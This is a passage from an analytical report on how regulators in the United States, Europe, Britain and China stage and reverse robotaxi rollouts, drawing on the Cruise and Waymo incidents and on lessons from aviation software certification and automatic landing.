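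Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a release passed easily or the board accepted a weak result. They also cannot count the releases the board has refused, which would give some indication of how strict it is.

Outsiders can check the results after a stage is approved. The insurers' institute did this for injuries on surface streets, and its result supports Waymo's. That is good evidence that the approval process has worked for city driving, but much weaker evidence about a new capability, where the question is whether the first miles will be safe. After Waymo approved public freeway service, its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The reviewers may have considered construction zones and accepted a risk they judged to be very small, or they may have tested them badly, which would be a defect in the review. Outsiders can't tell which happened.

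Leaving the review with the company has some merit, because its engineers know the system better than any regulator could and Waymo has disclosed more about its approval process than its competitors have. But Waymo could disclose more without giving away its software. If it published the crash rate it already predicts before each deployment, anyone could later compare the prediction with the actual rate, and a run of accurate predictions would be better evidence for the method than a description of it.

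### Tesla's order

Tesla put its software in many cars before it removed the driver from any of them. It began giving a version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to selected customers in October 2020, and by early 2023 about 400,000 owners in the United States and Canada had it. This was Level 2 assistance, which the owner had to supervise. Tesla's taxi service began in a small part of Austin in June 2025, with invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat. Rides without an employee aboard began there in January 2026.

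A company that follows Waymo's order learns how its cars perform without a human driver on a few streets, and must then find out whether that holds elsewhere. Engineers following Tesla's order see roads and weather from across a continent, including rare situations that a test fleet of a few hundred cars might not meet in years, but they can't directly observe how the car would perform without a human driver.

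The missing quantity is the share of dangerous errors that the human catches. If supervised cars crash at a rate s and their drivers catch a share p of the errors that would otherwise cause a crash, then without the drivers the rate would be

s / (1 − p)

The crash rate of supervised cars doesn't show how safe they would be unsupervised unless we also know what share of software errors the drivers catch. Suppose supervised cars have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, all from software errors that the driver missed. If drivers catch half of the errors that would otherwise cause injury crashes, unsupervised cars would have one crash per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 3.77 in Waymo's cities. If drivers catch 90%, the rate would be five, which is worse than the benchmark, and if they catch 99%, it would be 50.

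A company can estimate p by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, as Waymo does. Tesla has enough data to try this on a very large scale, but it has not published enough for anyone else to do it.

The two orders also put different people at risk. Waymo's early supervisors were trained employees whose job was to watch the car, while Tesla's were customers who had bought the software partly because it made driving less work, and whose attention could drift as the software improved. Both companies' cars also put other road users at risk, but Tesla had far more of them on the road, all over the country.

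Tesla's last step, however, was small. It removed the driver only in a limited area, so a serious flaw in the driverless service would at first have reached few people. Caution is a reason to object to the earlier stage, when Tesla gave the software to hundreds of thousands of drivers untrained in supervising it, before anyone outside the company could judge how well they did so.

### California's permits

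California's approvals come in sequence, but a single approval can add a lot of territory. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo's driverless service, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January, and the commission approved the expansion on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the new territory includes the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

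Waymo chose to open the approved area in stages. It planned to start driverless rides in San Diego later that summer and was still validating its cars in Sacramento. The approved area included both cities, so its boundaries would not have stopped Waymo from opening in both on the same day. Waymo states in its filing that it may adjust where and when its cars operate, and that it completes a validation process before going driverless in any new area.

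The CPUC was reviewing an updated passenger safety plan, which covers such things as how riders call for help, how staff arrange a replacement car and how Waymo trains firefighters and police. These are sensible things to check, but they would not reveal a car that drives badly. The DMV is responsible for assessing that. Under the rules by which Waymo first qualified, the manufacturer had to certify that it was satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars were safe.

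In April 2025, the DMV published draft rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles before a company could move from one kind of permit to the next. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car ten times as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 15 per cent chance of completing it without an injury crash. Meeting the minimum can therefore show that a company has done some serious testing, and engineers can learn a good deal from the details of those miles, but it proves almost nothing about the injury rate.

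Cities have less say than either agency. San Francisco's officials opposed the August 2023 permit, partly because driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews, but the CPUC granted it anyway. Anyone can protest a Waymo application within 20 days, but a protest alone cannot block it. NHTSA raised the same problem nationally in a letter of 8 July 2026, which told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter set no performance standard.

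A bill in Congress would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice. City transport officials are also asking for more influence, as NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) shows. They have a fair claim to be heard when the next stage is decided, because city crews see blocked fire engines long before such incidents show up in injury statistics. A veto for every city is harder to defend, because one council could keep out a service that had proved safe in a neighbouring city.

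### Britain, the European Union and China

Under Britain's 2024 Act, the minister will authorise a vehicle for specified locations and circumstances, and a company will answer for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle with no human in charge will also need a licensed operator. The government has been aiming to start the scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides separate permits for pilot passenger services. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority has to consent, which gives British cities the power that San Francisco lacked.

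The European Union's 2022 regulation allowed approval in small series, which limited a manufacturer to 1,500 cars of one type a year. The Commission said in 2025 that it intended to lift the limit, beginning with automated parking. A fleet of 1,500 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 75 million miles. If the taxis were twice as deadly as American human drivers, they would cause about 0.8 extra deaths a year.

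The limit can be applied without statistics or trust in the manufacturer, which is useful at the start, when nobody knows how good the car is. But no amount of evidence can lift it, so an excellent vehicle is held to the same 1,500 as a mediocre one. After a few years of good results, the reason for the limit would be gone, and it would keep out cars that prevent deaths.

Chinese city authorities have split the removal of the driver into smaller steps. In Beijing's pilot zone, companies moved the safety worker from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat in April 2022, and in March 2023 they won permission to carry passengers with no worker in the car. Tesla did something similar in Austin. With the worker in the passenger seat, a company learns less than it would from fully driverless operation, because the worker can still stop the car. People are also less protected than with a supervisor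 at the wheel, because the worker cannot easily steer. But the company can find out whether the car manages without someone making small corrections.

In November 2023, four Chinese ministries set up a national pilot that requires the manufacturer and the operator to apply together, with the support of the city where the cars will run. The joint application makes clear who is responsible. The first approvals, in December 2025, went to two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions but need a human ready to take over. Without public crash data, though, outsiders can't tell whether the approved cars should have passed.

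### No federal gate for most robotaxis

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. A robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet those standards regardless of its software. Most American robotaxis meet them, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so they need no federal permission to operate. NHTSA can investigate them and order recalls once they are on the road.

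Zoox needed NHTSA's permission because its car has no steering wheel or pedals. On 31 July 2026 the agency exempted the car from parts of eight standards for two years, after finding it at least as safe overall as one that complied. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows.

The exemption is the closest thing to a federal staged rollout. Under NHTSA's *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency issues an "operational authorization" that sets the initial limits, and the manufacturer can later ask to add places or capabilities. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists some of the conditions on Zoox. The cars may not run in bad weather, and trained remote staff must be available at all times. Zoox must disclose major software releases and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.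 NHTSA can suspend the authorization or order every car to stop.

This process is better than California's in several respects, because the regulator regularly receives evidence and controls the next step. But it applies to Zoox because its vehicles have no steering wheel, so a company with much worse software in an ordinary car would face no federal cap and no monthly report of this kind. The exemption also doesn't replace state permits. When Zoox received it, the company was still working with Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

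The exemption requirement may not last. NHTSA is rewriting the equipment standards that assume a human driver, including those for mirrors, windscreen wipers and brakes. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. There is little safety reason to require a pedal in such vehicles, and the agency intends to keep the braking performance requirements. But once the changes are complete, exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. A company like Zoox could then certify its own car without an exemption, and the monthly reports and staged authorizations that come with one would no longer apply unless another rule preserved them.

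### The planned federal test

The obvious replacement is a standard for driving itself, and NHTSA has begun work on one. Its entry in the federal regulatory agenda is called "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). The agency wants to identify the driving skills an ADS needs and assess each one with an objective, practicable and repeatable test. It also plans to choose measures that would predict safety and track it in service.

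The work is at the earliest formal stage. The agenda listed October 2026 for an advance notice, which is only a request for public comments, and none appears to have been published by early December. NHTSA had already used its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) to request comments in December 2020 on how to define and assess the safety of an ADS, and six years later there is still no standard.

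Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants the new requirements to be final before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, in an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). To gather data, NHTSA is paying for a $5 million, three-year project with an affiliate of SAE. If the three years run from the project's announcement in July 2026, it would end about six months after the term does. NHTSA would then have to finish the rule before all the data are in to meet Morrison's deadline.

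Certainty also has a drawback, because manufacturers who know every test in advance can prepare their software for those tests in particular. A car might then stop perfectly for the standard dummy at the standard crossing but miss a person in a wheelchair. Varying the scenarios would help, but it would make the test less repeatable. A fixed test is still worth having as a minimum, because it would reveal whether a company's car could recognise a fire engine, which no federal test does at present. It could not replace a review like Waymo's or monitoring in service.

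In September 2026 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, published a national strategy for automated vehicles covering the years to 2030. In it, the department promises the performance standard, faster exemptions and updated equipment rules, but the strategy is non-binding guidance. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), it leaves the division of powers unchanged, with NHTSA regulating vehicles and the states handling licensing and traffic law.

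In July the department's secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to go further, with a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws and an end to "restrictive deployment caps". He also wanted mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. Developers reasonably complain that after proving a car in Arizona they may have to start again, with different forms, in the next state. But state permits are the only official approval an ordinary robotaxi gets before it carries the public. If Congress overrode them before NHTSA had a performance standard, the company's own board would make the decision, unless the pilot programme included its own approval step.

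## When expansion is halted or reversed

A staged rollout limits harm only if someone scales it back when things go wrong. By then, customers rely on the company's service, and the regulator would have to admit that approving the last stage may have been a mistake. The company and the regulator will both find it easier to act if they have agreed beforehand what triggers a pullback and what evidence would let the cars return.

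A serious crash is an obvious reason to halt or reverse expansion, but a poor one to rely on alone. A large fleet will have some crashes however good it is, and a small one can have a bad fault for months without hurting anyone. Other reasons include a repeated error, even if it has so far been harmless, and a failed repair, which suggests that the company misunderstood the fault. Expansion may also be halted or reversed if the company withholds information, which undermines every gate because most of the evidence comes from the company.

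A regulator can also reverse an expansion partially, by cutting the number of cars, removing one kind of road from the operational design domain, or requiring a safety driver again. California's DMV used all of these measures between 2023 and 2026, against two companies.

### Cruise's summer in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. By August 2023 it had 400 vehicles in the city, according to *Cruise Agrees to Reduce Driverless Car Fleet in San Francisco After Crash*, a news report reposted by Ohio State University. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make expansion incremental and tie it to safety requirements, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). That August the commission instead approved what the city called unlimited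 expansion.

Within days, about ten Cruise cars stopped together in the North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets, and another got stuck in wet concrete. On 17 August a fire engine answering an emergency call hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. The car's passenger was hurt, though not severely.

The DMV opened an investigation and told Cruise to halve its active fleet, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

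The cut was a sensible response to the North Beach stoppage, because fewer cars can block fewer streets, but it did nothing about faults in the software that every car ran. If serious crashes happen at a constant rate per mile, halving the fleet only doubles the average wait for the next one, which in this case came just over six weeks after the cut.

### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 that evening an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

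| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her in the next lane at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
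| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian first and fled. The Cruise car had sped up the whole time she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The software also tracked her and the Nissan on converging paths but did not check whether they might collide. When she came back into the Cruise car's lane, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately.

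The car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. When an ADS cannot safely continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Remote staff connected only after it had started moving. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if a spinning wheel had not triggered another stop. Cruise's engineering consultants accepted that an attentive human driver would have known about an impact and investigated before driving on.

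Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from remote staff. This precaution would have caused little disruption after a crash like this one. It would cause more if the software also applied it to every harmless bump, because the waiting cars would block the road.

By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the crash would hardly have mattered under a rule based only on crash rates. The DMV instead reasoned that if one car could drive off with a person underneath it, others with similar software might do the same. It therefore stopped Cruise's driverless test cars as well, although the car in the crash was part of the public service.

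### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's staff briefed the DMV the next day. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise disclosed the later movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, gave a more charitable account in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the briefings that day. Staff meant to show it to officials by playing a full 45-second video, so they didn't mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The lawyers could not establish which video the DMV saw. They found no proof that staff meant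 to mislead officials, and blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that had left out the Nissan.

There are reasons to doubt the charitable account. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, and the firm interviewed none of the regulators. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Chapman's *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024) reported that NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Neither case establishes what the DMV saw on 3 October. But even by Cruise's own account, officials had to discover the worst fact about the crash themselves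 from a video shown over a bad connection.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists as grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Withholding information deserves a severe response even when the car's fault is modest. A fleet that averages three mishaps over a test distance has a 5 per cent chance of completing that distance without one. If the company reports only half its mishaps, the chance of an apparently clean record rises to 22 per cent. A regulator who suspects underreporting has to discount everything the company has reported, including the good results.

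A company that expects to lose its permits over a fault has a reason to hide it, so the penalty for concealment needs to be clearly worse than the penalty for the fault itself.

After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and replaced much of its leadership. GM ended funding for the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024 (GM, 2024), citing the time and money needed to expand the service and increased competition (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). The long interruption probably made both problems worse. The DMV had left Cruise a way to resume driverless operations, but GM decided that doing so wasn't worth the cost.

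### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

Waymo's public freeway service began in November 2025 and eventually covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars began driving into closed work zones. After incidents on 18 May, the company paused freeway rides nationwide. It called the pause voluntary, while the DMV has since referred to "prior restrictions", and both may be accurate. In June, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,871 cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The remedy was a software update, and the cars avoided highways until they had it. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series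 Of Incidents*.

Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back all the lanes behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

The DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway from 11 November. It called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

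The DMV has no authority over freeways in Arizona, Florida or Texas, where the cars have the same kind of software. Road workers in those states were relying on Waymo's decision to pause.

### A working safeguard or an overreaction

The order can be read as a staged rollout working as it should. Waymo had expanded to a harder kind of road, its cars had repeatedly made a dangerous error there, and the DMV barred them from those roads before anyone was hurt. Surface streets stayed open, so most of the service continued. The DMV could restrict only those roads partly because California's 2026 rules allow targeted restrictions, as Political Bytes (2026) reports.

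The lack of collisions is also less reassuring than it seems. Road workers behind cones depend on drivers staying out. If a car enters an empty part of the closure, luck may be the only reason nobody is killed. A regulator who waits for a collision before acting would be waiting for a worker to be hurt, even though the incursions had already shown the danger.

The failed repair strengthens this case. In July, Waymo believed its update had fixed the problem well enough to resume. By November, the DMV had good reason to doubt that Waymo understood the fault, and the company was planning to increase its fleet fivefold.

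One argument that the order was an overreaction is that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo described them as "largely isolated incidents", and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets. The repair may also have removed most of the fault. If a dozen incursions happened in the seven weeks before 18 May, the same rate would have produced about two dozen in the 14 weeks between the return and the Burlingame incident. News reports describe one closure in that time, which three cars entered. That would be a large improvement, but the comparison is rough because the gradual return probably meant fewer freeway miles at first, and some incursions may not have been reported in the news.

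Because of the order, some passengers will take slower routes in a Waymo, and others will use the same freeway in a car with a human driver. Suppose Waymo would have driven a million freeway miles a week in California and the ban lasts three months. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about 0.14 deaths over those 13 million miles. If Waymo's cars would have caused none outside work zones, the ban saves lives only if the expected number of deaths from incursions over the three months is above 0.14. A single incursion in that period would need at least a one-in-seven chance of killing someone to meet that threshold.

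A one-in-seven chance seems high for a car that can usually detect people and brake, but the example's assumptions favour Waymo. Freeways are safer per mile than the average American road, not every Waymo passenger would switch to a human driver, and Waymo has not published separate crash figures for freeways. If its cars would prevent a tenth as many deaths as the example assumes, the necessary chance falls to one in 70. The answer depends on how often an incursion would kill someone, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

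On balance the restriction looks reasonable because it is narrow, responds to a known fault that a repair had not removed, and gives up little benefit over a few months. It would be much harder to defend if it lasted for years, so the rules for lifting it matter, but they are vague. The DMV will review Waymo's fixes and decide whether freeway driving can safely resume, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but it has given no timetable and has not published the standard the fixes must meet.

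The zero-failure rule for test mileage could supply one. If the cars passed 300 varied closures in a row without an incursion, Waymo could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they would enter fewer than one in 100 similar closures. To claim fewer than one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 passes in a row. Waymo could collect some of this evidence on real freeways with its specialists at the wheel, and the rest on closed tracks. The DMV would still have to choose the acceptable rate and check that the test closures were as confusing as real ones.

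### Faults that every car shares

The three cars near Burlingame made the same mistake at the same place. That was a small example of a fleet-wide failure, in which shared software produces the same fault in many cars at once.

In December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymos stalled at intersections around the city (Awesome Capital, *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans*, 2025, a blog's copy of a news report). Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all behave the same way, and most eventually take a turn and go. After the outage, the DMV announced that it was writing standards for remote drivers and assistants.

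Waymo's school-bus recall, also in December 2025, concerned a software fault that could lead many cars, each acting separately, to drive past a school bus that had stopped for children. The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* reports that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in numerous states. Plenty of human drivers do this as well, and fining one of them does little to change the others. Automation has the advantage that a good update can correct a shared fault in every car within days, but a bad update can spread just as widely.

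Many of these failures begin with a car stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of stops that caused trouble. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. After a shooting there that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand. Stopping lowers the car's risk of hitting something, but it can endanger a patient waiting for an ambulance.

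Crash statistics would miss that patient, because nothing hit the car. In its July letter to developers, the US Department of Transportation called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. California has gone further and made some obstruction a formal reason for reversing a rollout. Companies there must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. A company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News.

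These rules work best for one badly placed car. If hundreds stall in the same hour, the remote staff may not be able to help them all, and ordering the cars to leave will not clear those that cannot move.

### The worst day and the average year

Take a fleet of 20,000 cars that drives a billion miles a year. At Waymo's surface-street rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, it would have 700 a year. Now add a one per cent chance each year of a software fault that causes one car in 20 to have an injury crash on a single day. The fault would cause 1,000 crashes if it happened, so it adds an average of

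0.01 × 1,000 = 10 crashes a year

The risk of a single day with more injury crashes than the fleet has in an ordinary year raises the long-run injury crash rate from 0.70 to 0.71 per million miles. That change is too small for a comparison with human drivers to reveal, and five years of records would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such day.

A fleet of 100 cars with the same fault would have the same average crash rate per mile as the larger fleet, but only five crashes on its worst day. Each failure often does more harm when many others happen at once, so the two fleets may not be equally safe even though their average crash rates match.

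For example, suppose a company has 20 recovery crews in a city, and each crew needs half an hour to move a stalled car. If ten cars stall, each blocks the road for half an hour, for a total of five hours of obstruction. If 800 stall, the crews can clear only 40 an hour and need 20 hours to finish. Adding up the time each car blocks the road gives 8,200 hours of obstruction. Eighty times as many stalled cars therefore cause 1,640 times as much obstruction, not counting the delay to crews who have to drive through the blocked streets.

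The company could hire more crews as it grows, but clearing all 800 cars within half an hour would take 800 crews, most of them idle on a normal day. It would be cheaper to build cars that can clear the road without human help when the signals or the data connection fail. Until a company has shown that its cars can do this, the number of cars in one area is part of the risk, however few crashes each car has.

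Releasing new software gradually helps with a bad update but doesn't protect against a weakness present in every version, such as difficulty with traffic lights that have lost power. For such weaknesses, the regulator needs to limit the number of cars that can fail together in one place, and a cap for each city would do this. The regulator could raise the cap after drills in which the company stops a large share of its cars and times how long it takes to clear the streets. The European small-series limit would not work for this purpose, because it counted vehicles of one type, and a manufacturer could have put all 1,500 in the same city.

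## How aviation and other fields introduce automation

Airlines have automated parts of the pilot's job since the 1960s, in steps that regulators had to approve, and flying became much safer over the same period. Advocates of caution often treat this history as a model for driverless cars. Some of aviation's methods would work well on roads, but others depend on conditions that don't exist there, and aviation's best-known safety figure is easy to misread.

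### One in a billion

Under American and European rules, any catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems must be "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The limit rises to about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one, which might injure some.

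The figure comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that every possible fault added up to less than this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

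10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to one kind of failure, such as losing all hydraulic power, and not to the whole aircraft. The limit for all the aircraft's systems together is 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. The European Commission's indicative limit for automated cars is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and covers the whole vehicle, so the gap between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ doesn't mean that regulators accept a hundred times as much risk from cars. The two 10⁻⁷ limits still aren't equivalent, because one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

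A fixed hourly limit allows more accidents as a fleet grows. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives another derivation of 10⁻⁹, based on 100 aircraft that together fly about ten million hours over their working lives. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a total accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow 1.5 accidents a year. The FAA has kept the figure because airliners designed under it have had an acceptable record in service.

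The rule also has requirements beyond the 10⁻⁹ figure. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails by running many pumps until they break. Software fails in situations that its developers got wrong, not through wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes.

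In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units running at the same time, the average wait for a failure would be 114 years.

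Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could do better by fixing bugs as they found them. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after programmers removed the first bug and less than 0.1 per cent after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Having several teams write separate versions and combining their outputs by vote doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show that the teams' mistakes are independent.

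Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that a software developer followed a demanding process. As Bishop and colleagues point out, they don't ask for statistical proof that the software is safe. The DO-178B guidelines, which Rushby describes, classify software by the worst harm its failure could do. Developers of the most critical software must meet 66 objectives, compared with 28 for the least critical software that has any objectives. They must trace every requirement to the corresponding code and tests, and people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* describes the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

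It is not obvious how trying harder produces a particular failure rate. Rushby connects the two by asking how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

This is close to the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, and relies on the development process to make imperfection very unlikely. Rushby doubted that the process alone could make it that unlikely. Several incidents suggested that recent aircraft software failed about once in ten million hours, or more often. If extensive flight testing had reduced the chance that imperfect software fails to one in 1,000, the process would only have needed to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in 10,000 to achieve that rate.

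When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Flight software had failed in less serious ways, almost always because programmers had correctly implemented a mistaken requirement.

The guidelines have since become DO-178C, and NASA researchers have written out the safety argument that the guidelines only imply, in a report published by the FAA. In a later talk, *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby advised finding out why certification works before extending it to other fields, such as cars.

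### Landing in worse and worse visibility

Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research team, began work on automatic landing at the end of the Second World War. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's head, Charnley, reported extensive flight tests in all weathers. Passengers first experienced part of an automatic landing on 10 June 1965, when a Trident airliner carrying 80 of them landed at Heathrow. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade-journal column, reported that the aircraft performed an automatic flare, raising its nose just before touchdown to soften the landing.

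The weather that day was fair, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a post on a pilots' forum. Crews had previously been allowed to use the automatic flare only on training flights. The airline gained experience by introducing it to passenger service in good visibility, when the pilots could still see the runway and take over.

Regulators then approved automatic landing in progressively worse visibility, measured as runway visual range (the distance a pilot can see along the runway).

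| Category | Lowest runway visual range | Height by which the pilot must see enough to land |
|---|---|---|
| I | About 1,800 ft | 200 ft |
| II | 1,200 ft | 100 ft |
| IIIa | 700 ft | Below 100 ft, or no set height |
| IIIb | 150 ft | Below 50 ft, or no set height |
| IIIc | No limit | No set height |

Flying's *You Could Fly a Cat II ILS* gives the limits for Category II, and the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, an older circular, gives those for Category III. The Trident received approval for Category II in 1968, IIIa in 1972 and IIIb in 1975. Getting from an automatic flare in fair weather to a landing in thick fog took ten years, after some 20 years of research.

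At each stage, the automatic system had to take over more of the pilot's backup role. A "fail-passive" system can stop working after a fault as long as it leaves the aircraft steady and close to its path. The pilot then has to act, so the FAA required the pilot to see the runway by a height of 50 feet. A "fail-operational" system has enough redundancy to finish the landing after a fault in the last 100 feet of descent. The FAA (2017) allows touchdown in visibility as low as 700 to 300 feet, depending on the redundancy of the landing system and of the system that steers the aircraft along the runway afterwards.

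Britain's Air Registration Board set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate for manual landings. Nobody could fly enough test landings to count accidents that rare, so engineers measured how far each touchdown was from the intended spot and used the spread to estimate how often an aircraft would miss the runway.

For approval, the aircraft, the airport's equipment, the crew's training and the airline's maintenance all had to meet standards. A new concept also needed demonstrations covering the weather, the equipment and pilots' typical responses to failures. Under a process that the FAA (2006) described for its inspectors, each airline went through five phases and could still be refused.

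Under Category IIIc, a pilot who could see nothing could land but not taxi to the terminal. The FAA removed the definitions of IIIa, IIIb and IIIc in 2011, according to AIN's *Draft AC Reflects Changes to IFR Approaches* (2018).

### Flying farther from an airport

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at the speed they could fly on one engine. Regulators feared that after one engine failed, the other would fail before the aircraft could land. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit under a programme called extended-range twin-engine operations (ETOPS). The main requirement for an extension was a low rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet.

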